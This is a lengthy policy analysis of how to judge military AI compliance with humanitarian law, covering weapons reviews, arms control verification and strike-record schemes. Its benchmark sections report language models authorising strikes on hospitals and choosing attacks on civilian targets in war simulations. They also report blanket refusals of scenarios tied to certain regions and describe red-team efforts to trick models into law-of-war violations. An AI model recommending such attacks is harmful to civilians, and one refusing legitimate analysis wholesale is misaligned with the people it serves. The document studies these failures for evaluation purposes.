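The United States has a policy on legal reviews and a separate procedure for autonomous weapons, which comes from Directive 3000.09, first issued by the Pentagon in 2012. In a 2023 announcement, the Department of Defense said that senior officials must review autonomous weapons before anyone develops or fields them, unless an exemption applies. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, President Trump ordered an update of the directive on June 5, 2026, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline was 90 days later, in early September. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update might compress testing and limit human judgement over the use of force. Some barriers may well be unnecessary, but an outsider cannot assume that the American procedures from 2023 still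 apply.

Congress has added its own check. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes an amendment on legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. The section's title refers to notification of waivers, so lawmakers may hear about exceptions that the public doesn't hear about.

Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that legal reviews were "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful weapons. This policy statement came years before the Gaza war and cannot show whether anyone reviewed Lavender.

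Much less is publicly known about how Russia and China review weapons. Both are parties to the protocol, so they must carry out reviews. The lack of a public account is not evidence that they don't, because a state may keep its procedures secret as well as its findings.

### From reviewing to complying

A government that publishes its procedures may be tempted to argue as follows:

1. Country A reviews its military AI, and country B does not.
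2. A's reviews keep out systems that it could not use lawfully and restrict the use of others.
3. A's forces therefore have systems better suited to lawful use than B's.
4. Forces with such systems comply better with humanitarian law.
5. So A's AI complies better than B's.

The first premise claims that A reviews its military AI and that B does not. A can support the first claim by describing its own reviews, though it may leave out decision-support software. B's silence is only weak evidence for the second. Suppose that 20 of 40 states review their military AI, that only eight of those 20 talk about it in public, and that no state lies. Then 12 of the 32 silent states carry out reviews, so a silent state has a 37.5 percent chance of being one that reviews, compared with 50 percent for a state picked at random from all 40.

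The second premise depends on the quality of the reviews. One government might have a committee of lawyers and engineers test a target classifier for six months, while another might have one official read the manufacturer's brochure and sign a form. Both governments could truthfully say they had reviewed the classifier. Secrecy makes it hard to tell the two kinds of review apart, and Buchan notes that secrecy also makes reviews inconsistent.

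Even if A's reviews are good, the third premise does not follow. B may test its software thoroughly for purely military reasons, such as making sure a missile aimed at a barracks doesn't hit a bakery instead, and its engineers may never call this a legal review. Military testing would not catch every legal problem, though, since a commander might be satisfied with a weapon that destroys both the barracks and the bakery.

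The fourth premise is the least secure, because forces do not always use a system in the conditions that reviewers approved. Suppose a classifier mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones on open roads by day and 20 percent in towns at dusk, and reviewers approve it only for open roads by day. If 40 percent of the civilian vehicles it examines in the war are in towns at dusk and the rest are on open roads by day, its overall error rate will be 9.2 percent (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20), more than four times the rate in the approved setting. This could happen even if the review was excellent. Bruun and Goussac make the same point about staff who don't understand a system's limits. Approving a classifier also doesn't determine how many civilian deaths a commander will later accept in an attack.

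So the argument doesn't prove the claim, but there is a good case that A's reviews are evidence in its favour.

### Why reviews still count

No international inspectors check military AI, so Goussac and Liivoja regard national reviews as states' main way to show that they can use it lawfully. In a serious review, someone has to ask for error rates before commanders urgently need the system. The review also leaves documents that a court or parliamentary committee may later demand.

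Reviews also record known faults, which makes it harder to call later deaths unforeseeable. A state that intended to ignore the findings would have a reason not to produce them, so a thorough review is some evidence of good faith, especially if the state has agreed to let others see parts of it.

A review that changed something is much stronger evidence than the fact that a review took place. If a ministry has rejected two systems and banned a third from towns, its lawyers probably have some influence. A ministry that has approved every system for 20 years may have excellent engineers, or its legal reviews may be a formality.

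Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states could disclose how they carry out weapons reviews, at what stages and against which standards, without publishing the outcome of any particular review. Anyone comparing two militaries would need somewhat more information.

| What a state could publish | Example | What it could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Two lawyers and three engineers assess each system before purchase and after retraining | Their advice on a particular system |
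| Test conditions | 4,000 images of vehicles in towns, a third of them taken at night | The images and the sensors |
| Error rates by setting | 3 percent of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged by day, 11 percent at night | The disguises that fool the software |
| Restrictions imposed | No use in towns at night without a second sensor | Where forces are using it |

Publishing how often the software flags civilians by mistake would help an enemy less than publishing how often it misses a missile launcher. A ministry worried about revealing weaknesses could publish broad ranges, or wait to publish until it has replaced the software. It could also invent the figures, and proving that nobody has altered a record does not prove that the record was accurate when it was made.

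### Lawyers, staff and training

Other procedures need the same scrutiny. Directives are easy to read and compare, but a government can rewrite one in 90 days. The number of legal advisers is harder to fake. Additional Protocol I requires states to make advisers available to commanders when necessary, though a commander need not take their advice. Shoker and Dorsey report that during the war in Iran, Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the corps of military lawyers. Even if the review cuts no positions, lawyers who fear for their jobs may be slower to object to a strike.

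The clearest public staffing figures are for the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023. According to Shoker and Dorsey's account of a Pentagon report, its staff fell from roughly 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. They call this a reduction of about two thirds, but it is more than three quarters. A former staff member wrote in Just Security that the Pentagon risks dismantling the centre meant to house its work on civilian protection.

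The loss of 31 people is good evidence that the Pentagon has less capacity to study civilian harm than it had in 2024, though some of their work may have moved elsewhere. It does not show that any particular strike was unlawful. It is also poor evidence that the United States protects civilians less than Russia or China does, because a military that never set up such a centre has no cuts to report.

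Counting how often operators reject a wrong recommendation that an instructor has slipped into an exercise would measure their training better than counting classroom hours, though hours are easier to count. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, proposes that specialist teams try to trick AI systems into breaking the law of war and then give operators a guide to the weaknesses they find. He also describes tests for particular rules. In the test for distinction, a system would have to classify convoys of identical pickup trucks that both civilians and fighters drive. In the test for proportionality, testers would give a planning model a command post near a school and see whether it suggests a smaller bomb or advises against the strike. Callahan works for Scale AI, which builds and tests AI for the military, so he has a commercial interest in more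 testing. The tests are still sensible, though he gives no results from a system in service.

Investigations are probably the best procedural evidence when they lead to a change outsiders can see. In 2022, the year after the mistaken strike in Kabul, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and the protection centre grew out of that effort. For a while, this was a fair reason to think the American military learned from its mistakes. The later cuts have weakened that evidence, so an investigator should ask whether a reform is still in force.

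### Testing public models

Outsiders can also run proxy tests, which use a public model in place of the military version, because some militaries and their suppliers build on models that anyone can use. Scale AI made Defense Llama by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 (training it further for a particular purpose). Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an earlier Llama model for military use. In June 2026, Trump also ordered the Pentagon to adapt commercial and open-source AI.

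The simplest tests check whether a model knows the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions to 21 models, based on American texts about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Scores ranged from 81 to 95 percent, while guessing among the three options would give about 33 percent. In one question, an attack with a significant military advantage would probably kill 15 civilians. The model had to pick the correct statement of the proportionality rule, but did not have to decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Some questions have little to do with targeting, such as one about a senior officer's financial disclosure form.

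Another approach is to ask a model for something unlawful and see whether it refuses. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations, including requests for advice on attacking civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent of them. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether a model would catch a targeting officer's mistake when the request doesn't say that the people in the building are civilians.

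Scenario tests come closer to a real decision. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names and asked nine models to draft a plan of action for each. Some scenarios involve human shields or military equipment near a protected building. The score is the share of a model's recommendations that were lawful. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 percent, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5, and the large open models between 76 and 82. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored 31 to 39 percent, and sometimes authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

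Refusing more often did not mean complying better. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 percent of the scenarios and Claude refused 8 percent, but Claude scored higher. All three closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, so the results show very little about how they would behave in Gaza. No model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union.

The gap between the large and small models is too wide to dismiss, but the ranking of the top models is less certain. Three AI models graded the answers using checklists written by military lawyers, and all three were also among the models being tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with human experts about 89 percent of the time on average. With that much grading error, a lead of 3.5 points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

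*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how models behave as a crisis develops. In each simulation, one model played six imaginary states for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per state per turn from a list of 30. The list included five attacks on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power plant. The study ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

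Gemini 2.5 attacked at least one civilian target in 17 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in 67 percent. They averaged 0.9, 1.5 and 3.5 such attacks per simulation, respectively. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on past attacks, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected toll per attack rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped early would have missed some of the most harmful choices.

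Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions (six states taking three actions per turn for 14 turns), so even Llama's 3.5 attacks were about 1.4 percent of the possible total. A longer simulation would give every model more chances to make such an attack. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many kinds of attack may have encouraged violence. With only 30 simulations per model, the data show a clear difference between Gemini and Llama but not between Gemini and GPT-4o.

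Three of these four experiments tested GPT-4o. The model answered 95 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and refused more than 98 percent of the unlawful requests, yet it attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. A supplier could quote the first two results while a critic quoted only the simulations. Evidently, a model can know a rule and refuse to break it on request, yet fail to follow it over a long series of decisions. A targeting system probably depends most on that last ability.

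### What a proxy test leaves out

The military version of a model may differ a great deal from the public one. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team that included researchers from the South Korean arms company Hanwha Systems adapted a small version of Qwen, a Chinese open model. They trained it on thousands of US military and government documents, then on 255,000 questions and answers about doctrine and defence news. They started from a version that its developer had not yet trained to act as a chatbot, so the public chatbot's refusals would be a poor guide to what their model would refuse. Their benchmark tests knowledge of defence matters but not the choice of targets.

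Fine-tuning could make a model more careful or less. Drinkall argues that developers find it hard to remove a model's biases, so the risks he found could plausibly persist in military versions. That is a good reason to test those versions, but he does not claim that his results predict how they will behave.

Classified data may matter more than the model. Benchmark scenarios usually state what the target is, but in Minab the database was wrong. A model that never attacked a school in a benchmark would still recommend striking a school that its data labelled a military building, unless it had another source to check. A language test also cannot measure how well Maven's image software distinguishes a water truck from a launcher.

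Officers are also more likely to notice that intelligence is old if the interface shows its age in red beside each target than if they have to go through two menus to find it.

How many errors get through also depends on the people using the model. Suppose that 10 percent of model X's recommendations are wrong, but its operators catch 90 percent of the errors. Model Y is wrong 4 percent of the time, but its operators trust it and catch only half. Of 1,000 recommendations, 10 errors get past X's operators and 20 get past Y's, yet Y would score better on a benchmark of the models alone. Shoker and Dorsey therefore argue for testing the whole system, including the data, the command structure and the time people have to decide.

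Proxy tests are more useful for finding faults that a military ought to rule out. Li and colleagues, for instance, compressed the small models to reduce the memory they needed, as a military might do to run one on a drone or a field laptop. One model's share of lawful recommendations fell from 31 percent to 7.5 percent. A ministry that uses compressed models should be able to say whether it repeated its legal tests after compressing them.

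Weapons reviews and outside tests are much less useful for deciding which military complies better. Callahan reports that in tests by Scale AI and the think tank CSIS, models were more likely to recommend escalation to the United States or Britain than to China, Russia or India, so the same model may advise two countries differently. Llama's poor result in Drinkall's simulations is a reason to question both Defense Llama and the Chinese adaptation, but it provides no basis for ranking them.

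## What arms control verification can and cannot supply

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other check some of their most dangerous weapons, although neither trusted the other. The methods they used work best on objects that an inspector can see and count. They are less suited to checking whether one military's AI complies with humanitarian law better than another's, because that depends on how well people and software choose what to attack.

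### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing, and verification means judging from that information whether the state is keeping an agreement. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, for example, allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites monitoring the Soviet Union photographed a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Verification meant deciding whether that radar broke the treaty. For six years the Soviet government denied that it did, saying the radar was for tracking objects in space, and then admitted the violation.

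One way states verify arms control agreements is through national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence and need no cooperation from the other side. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, note that the ABM Treaty and the SALT agreements on long-range missiles relied on them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification clause, perhaps because a battleship under construction is hard to hide.

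In a data exchange, each state declares what it has. Under New START, their last nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia told each other twice a year how many missiles, bombers and warheads they had deployed. Each could then check the other's declarations with satellites and inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Routine inspections are regular visits to declared sites. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a method that inspectors used under the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Challenge inspections are visits to sites that another state finds suspicious,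 even if nobody has declared them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand one at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

Independent groups can also do some of the checking. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines has no inspectors, but its members must report on the mines they hold and destroy. Since 1999 a network of researchers has published *Landmine Monitor*, which compares those reports with other evidence and covers states that never joined. The most similar work on air strikes comes from casualty recorders such as Airwars, but they usually have no official declarations to compare with their findings.

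### Adequate verification

No inspection system finds everything, so negotiators aim for adequate verification, meaning a good chance of finding any violation that matters while there is still time to respond. In *AI Verification*, a paper for the research centre CSET, Mittelsteadt (2021) takes this test from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who called it "effective" verification. Mittelsteadt adds that even a system that falls short can discourage cheating if cheaters cannot be sure of escaping notice.

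Suppose a treaty bans a type of warhead that fits on drones, and inspectors open 100 of a state's 1,000 drones, chosen at random. If one drone carries the warhead, they have a 10 percent chance of finding it. If 30 do, they have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. They would miss most trivial cheating but would very probably catch cheating large enough that it could affect a battle. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, also point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less close monitoring than a limit of zero, because a secret bomb changes much less when the state already has 100.

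Nitze's test for violations was military significance, which is the wrong standard for humanitarian law. Bombing a packed shelter may be a terrible crime even if it makes no difference to the war. Detecting the crime afterward cannot save the people in that shelter, though it may protect others from later attacks.

Comparing two forces requires less complete detection, because when the gap between their records is wide, the ranking can be correct even if verification misses many cases. Verification is therefore adequate for a comparative claim if it would probably reveal any errors large enough to reverse the ranking.

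### Counting weapons and judging attacks

Most arms control treaties limit the number of some object or ban it altogether. Alwardt (2021), in *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, explains that inspectors have mostly detected and counted easily identifiable weapons, such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships. Under a complete ban, one observation can prove a violation. If an inspector finds a newly made nerve gas shell in a depot, the army has broken the ban, however carefully it meant to use the shell.

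Targeting software is lawful to own, and how much of it a force has does not show whether the force complies with humanitarian law. A force with 10,000 AI-guided drones may choose its targets more carefully than a force with ten. Comparing their compliance requires judging hundreds of separate attacks, including those that harmed nobody, and each judgment depends partly on what the attacker knew. The usual arms control verification tools would each supply part of that evidence.

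| Tool | What it could show about AI-assisted attacks | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Where strikes landed, and sometimes what officers said on the radio | What the software recommended |
| Data exchange | Which AI systems each force says it has in service | How staff use them |
| Routine inspection | A system's code and settings on the day of the visit | Later changes |
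| Challenge inspection | The records at a suspect headquarters soon after an attack | Anything that staff deleted beforehand |
| Independent civil monitoring | Who died and what stood nearby | What the attacker knew |

When negotiators cannot see what worries them, they sometimes restrict something visible instead. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, though the real concern was the nuclear warheads on them. Scharre and Lamberth suggest a similar approach to swarms of small drones that attack people. States could ban all small armed drones, because a ban on only the "smart" ones would be difficult to verify. That might save many lives, but it would not help anyone compare two militaries' compliance with humanitarian law, since it would remove the carefully used drones along with the others.

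### Why software defeats advance inspection

Inspectors could examine 200 drones at an air base on Monday and correctly report that each one needs an operator's command before it can attack. If a technician installs an update on Tuesday that lets the drones choose their own targets, the report will be wrong about all 200, even though the drones' wings, cameras and explosives haven't changed.

Scharre and Lamberth regard the ease of changing software as the main weakness of inspecting AI weapons. A state that wants to cheat on a missile treaty has to build missiles, which takes factories and time, but it can copy new software to a whole fleet quickly. Some drones may not need an update, because the operator can switch between remote control and autonomous attack. An inspector who finds that switch learns what the drone can do, but not which setting a crew will choose in battle.

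Inspectors of military AI have no equivalent of the neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification worked because trained experts could independently check physical measurements against objective standards. Researchers are trying to understand how neural networks reach their outputs, but their methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

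With target lists, the change that matters may be in how people review the names rather than in the software. A commander who is short of targets can tell analysts to spend 20 seconds on each name instead of 20 minutes. An inspector could read every line of the code before and after that order and find no difference.

### The case that nobody can verify limits on AI

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, wrote in its 2021 final report that arms control of AI weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that Russia and China would comply. A state that obeyed an unverifiable ban might face an enemy that had ignored it.

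Much of the evidence supports the commission. Alwardt, who is much keener on arms control than the commission is, accepts that inspectors cannot assess a drone's software from the outside and that states want their weapons to remain "black boxes". A state could demonstrate a weapon to inspectors but would have plenty of opportunity to deceive them. He also warns that inspectors would soon be overstretched if they had to examine large numbers of drones one by one.

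The commission left room for change by writing "currently," and it also called for research into verification. Its conclusion was about agreements to limit weapons. If that conclusion is right, an inspector cannot reliably confirm that a weapon is free of AI, let alone that its users respect distinction or proportionality. But an investigator can establish that a missile hit a school without knowing what software guided it.

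### The CSET proposals

Mittelsteadt thinks inspectors could learn something useful without seeing a whole weapon. A drone has subsystems for navigation, fuel, communications and weapons release, among others. If a treaty requires a human to decide on each use of force, he argues, inspectors mainly need to see the weapons-release subsystem. The owner would open it as a "verification zone" and could keep the rest closed as "quarantine zones". Inspectors would assume that the quarantine zones might contain AI.

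The inspectors would then trace where an order to fire could come from. If it could come from a closed zone, they could not rule out that AI had given it, but if it could come only from a human operator through open subsystems, they could conclude that AI was unable to fire the weapon. A short piece of software, which Mittelsteadt calls a checkpoint, would block orders from anywhere else and be simple enough for an inspector to understand. Most existing weapons do not separate their parts this neatly, so states would probably have to wait for new designs. Opening a subsystem to foreign inspectors could also make it easier to hack.

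A less intrusive method is to look for specialised AI chips. As with wreckage, a missing chip does not rule out AI, and Mittelsteadt accepts that ordinary processors may be enough for small drones. Searching for chips would be pointless for a system like Maven, because the Pentagon already says that Maven uses AI, and finding the processors in a data centre would not show what anyone did with Maven's results.

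Mittelsteadt also proposes several ways to detect changes after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could compute a hash of the approved code and compare it with one computed on their next visit, or a device on the weapon could compute hashes and send them out regularly. Inspectors could also keep a scrambled copy of the code that they could compare but not understand, though the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has said that people can undo the best current scrambling in about a day. A sensor could also record the faint radiation that electronics emit as they run and raise an alarm if the pattern changed. DARPA-funded research on a nearly identical technique detected malware more than 99 percent of the time.

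These devices would work less well in a war. Ageing chips, power lines and radar jamming can all alter the radiation, and jamming is common on modern battlefields. A drone that regularly transmitted hashes might also give away its position. A new hash does not show whether a change matters, so a force that repaired its software every week would set off an alarm every week. A hash of the code also leaves out the data, so it would not have flagged the outdated record for the school in Minab.

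Even if everything worked, these methods would reveal only whether a weapon contains AI and whether AI can fire it, and Mittelsteadt does not claim more. One of his checkpoints would let AI pass target coordinates to the weapon but leave the order to fire to a person. An operator who approved every set of coordinates after a glance would satisfy it. The inspection would establish that a person gave the order, but not whether that person had checked that the people at those coordinates were fighters, or whether the attack was proportionate.

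### Checking conduct after use

The alternative is to examine what weapons do, as Kallenborn does with drone wreckage. Alwardt similarly proposes that states agree on worldwide rules of engagement for uncrewed weapons, such as restricting their use in cities or reserving certain decisions for people. These rules would apply whatever the weapon contained, so nobody would have to settle whether a particular drone was civilian or military. Alwardt admits that no one has a proven way to verify compliance.

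Scharre and Lamberth also see promise in regulating behaviour that others can observe. States might agree on how uncrewed ships should act near other vessels, and a captain could see that one had come too close without knowing its algorithm. This approach does not work for software inside a headquarters, which other states cannot observe. History is also discouraging, since early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities collapsed during wars. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have usually lasted longer than rules allowing a weapon against some targets but not others. Distinction and proportionality are rules of the less durable kind, though they bind each party even if its enemy breaks them.

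Despite these weaknesses, checking after use is the only one of the three approaches that could reveal much about distinction, because investigators start with a particular attack and try to establish who and what was there. They could also find a breach of proportionality, but except in extreme cases they would need the attacker's own estimates and reasons. Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud have proposed that states keep protected records of each attack, which could supply some of that evidence.

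Advance inspection would still be a useful supplement. If inspectors had established that a type of drone could not fire without an operator, and investigators later found one in the ruins of a clinic, its owner would struggle to claim that the software had fired by itself. But the investigators would need reason to believe that nobody had changed the drone since the inspection.

### Why rivals keep inspectors out

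Even with better technology, verification would still face a political problem. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because the access that proves a state's compliance can also expose its weaknesses. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where the fuel is and how many guards are on duty.

They set this out in a mathematical model with two conditions. The first is that monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 unit and has a 20 percent chance of success. Compared with having no deal, success is worth 30 units and keeping the deal is worth 10. The cheat loses that 10 if the programme succeeds, because the new weapon becomes obvious, or if it fails and the other side detects it. Ignoring the small discount for delay, the expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5 and the expected loss is (0.2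 + 0.8*t*) × 10, where *t* is the chance of detection. The loss is at least as large as the gain once *t* reaches 37.5 percent.

If satellites alone provide a 40 percent chance of detection, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. If satellites provide only 20 percent, the state has to let inspectors in. Their access must raise the chance of detection enough to support a deal, without revealing so much that the other side would rather exploit the information, for example by attacking, than keep the deal. If access reveals that much once the chance of detection reaches 30 percent, no level of access satisfies both conditions, and the two states go on arming even though both would prefer an agreement.

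Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq had hidden such programmes before, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq's secrecy was not entirely innocent, since it planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended. Still, the case suggests that a military may refuse to open its targeting records for reasons other than guilt.

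With targeting software, the information most useful to an inspector is also some of the most dangerous to reveal. A military can confirm that a headquarters uses AI without disclosing much, and the Pentagon does so freely. To judge whether analysts properly verified a target, an inspector would need the intelligence behind it, and might also learn whom the military plans to attack next. Inspection does less harm to a state whose press already reports on its armed forces, so the same access would probably harm China or Russia more than the United States. The harm also decreases with time, since the file on a strike from two years ago reveals less than a live target list.

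In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain that the severity of this problem depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes many other secrets when the technology is widely used. Nuclear material for a power station can be hard to distinguish from material for a bomb, but the work takes place in a few specialised plants, so states have been willing to admit inspectors. Drones and cyber weapons have both problems, which puts them in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where hardly any agreements have emerged.

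Targeting software seems to fit the dead zone. Maven is widespread in the US military and has run on language models from companies that also serve the public. Vaynman and Volpe's results are therefore a reason for pessimism about inspecting such software, but they don't test the case directly. The study covered 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms and left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, which would exclude most decision-support software. Vaynman and Volpe expected most of the excluded technologies to be widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, but they also thought states had little to gain from limiting them.

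Their measure also concerns the distinction between military and civilian use, and Maven's military status is not in dispute. An inspector comparing two forces would have to tell careful use of such a system from careless use, and both may involve the same screens, data and staff.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The CCW works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement, leaving open whether it would be binding. Since 2024 the Dutch chair has led work on a draft known as the "rolling text". The number of states that support negotiating from that draft grew from 42 in September 2025 to over 70 a year later, according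 to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

In October 2026 a Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed negotiations that would produce a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons later that month, more than the number committed to a treaty. During the CCW's review conference in November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots put that number at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 as states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one.

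The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the other phrase was gone. Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, but the outcome he describes matches Jurist's account.

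The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and only then will states decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States argued for voluntary norms, while Russia said existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

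None of the wordings that Løvold quotes from that week mentions verification. The parent treaty, the CCW, has no formal verification system, so the experts would have to create one, and either the United States or Russia could veto it. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, decades of negotiation have failed to give it a verification system, partly because the same research serves both medicine and weapons and because so many laboratories can do it.

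Even without inspectors, an agreement that banned sending self-targeting drones into towns would give journalists and UN monitors a clear rule to apply to the drones they find there, much as *Landmine Monitor* applies the mine ban. But the experts' mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Unless states widen it, even a binding protocol with inspectors would leave out Maven, Lavender and Gospel, because people make the final decision to attack.

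## Records that states could agree to disclose

A state that will not let inspectors near its weapons might still agree to seal a record of each attack and open some of the records later. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed this for a treaty that would forbid weapons from choosing their own targets, and *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) restated it with some changes. Each state would keep its own records. An outside body, the treaty implementing organisation, would receive only a hash and a time stamp for each attack, and could later ask to see particular records.

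### One strike, from launch to audit

In a hypothetical strike, an operator is flying an armed drone over a valley 300 kilometres from her base. At 14:01, software marks a parked truck as a likely rocket launcher. The operator zooms in and sees long tubes under a tarpaulin, and her commander tells her to attack. She fires at 14:02:40, and the missile kills three men. The military announces that it destroyed a rocket crew. People in the valley say the men were farmers with irrigation pipes.

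Under the scheme, her console has been saving the video and other data she saw, the commands she received and gave, and a camera view of her hands on the controls. It has also saved codes identifying her and her commander, which could come from physical keys that the weapon needs to work. All of these records stay with the state.

Suppose an operator presses a button at 14:02:40 to fire a drone's weapon. A device at her console, called a glass box because its design is public, computes a hash of the data from around the attack and stamps it with that time. A second glass box, on the drone, detects the launch, stamps it 14:02:41 and stores a hash of the drone's own data. Straight after the launch, the console sends its hash and time stamp to the drone, whose glass box then holds evidence that the two were in contact. The order of the times is also consistent with a command from the operator.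 If the drone had fired at 14:02:38, before she pressed the button, the state would have to explain why.

A drone that destroys itself in the attack can't return with its glass box, so it would send its data to the console beforehand, and the console would compute both hashes.

Some weeks later, inspectors download the hashes from both boxes. Anyone who stole the inspectors' collection would get only gibberish and a list of times. Ten months after the strike, the organisation asks for the full record. The state hands it over, and the inspectors recompute its hash, which matches the one they hold.

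In the 2013 version, the organisation could ask for a record only when it had enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack. Altmann now adds random selection, and expects the delay to be months but probably not much more than a year. He thinks the main problem is political will, and that the technology is a small obstacle because armed forces already routinely record their remote-control attacks. He also accepts that researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat.

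### From human control to lawful conduct

The record from the valley would show that a person chose the truck and fired, which is all that Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme to prove. It would not show whether the tubes were rockets. Their paper requires the commander to have enough information, without relying on a machine's assessment, to tell combatants from civilians and to judge that the attack is worth the risk to civilians. A commander without that information must hold fire. But a few minutes of video will seldom show whether he met this standard, because his reasons may come from a phone call the day before.

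To assess compliance with humanitarian law, the state would have to record more:

| Rule | What the record would also need | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | The intelligence behind the target, the software's output and confidence, and any reports that pointed the other way | A confidence score of 71 percent, and an informant's tip that rockets were arriving by truck |
| Proportionality | The estimate of civilian deaths and the military advantage the commander expected | An estimate of no civilian deaths, and a note that the launcher could reach a town of 40,000 |
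| Precautions | The checks, the time available and the alternatives | Whether anyone considered waiting to see the crew unload the truck |

These entries need time stamps from before the attack, because the note about the town is much weaker evidence if the commander wrote it after hearing that the dead were farmers.

When software nominates targets from a database, the record also has to start long before the launch. In Minab, a record of the last few minutes before launch would probably have shown officers carrying out a properly approved order, because the mistake was in an old database entry. The scheme covers only remotely operated weapons, so states would also have to extend it to crewed aircraft and cruise missiles.

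How well outsiders can examine an attack depends on which records a state discloses. On the night of April 1, 2024, Israeli drones struck three vehicles of the aid group World Central Kitchen in Gaza and killed seven people. Three days later, the Israeli military showed officials from the victims' countries a grainy clip of about five minutes that left out the strikes. Australia then sent Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, who watched 90 minutes of unedited video without sound. In the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), he attributes the clip's poor quality to editing and transmission and thinks it was probably not deliberate.

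The video showed a guard on an aid truck firing into the air, and an operator watching it mistook something a driver was carrying for a gun. That explains only part of what went wrong. The brigade that attacked had not received the details of the convoy's agreed movements. A senior commander had also ordered no more strikes around aid convoys that night, but brigade staff decided that the order no longer applied once the vehicles had left a warehouse. Nobody identified the second and third vehicles again before firing, which broke the military's own rules and, Binskin concluded, appears to have led to six of the seven deaths. To find all this, an auditor would need the orders and messages as well as the video, preferably with sound.

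### Unaltered, complete and lawful

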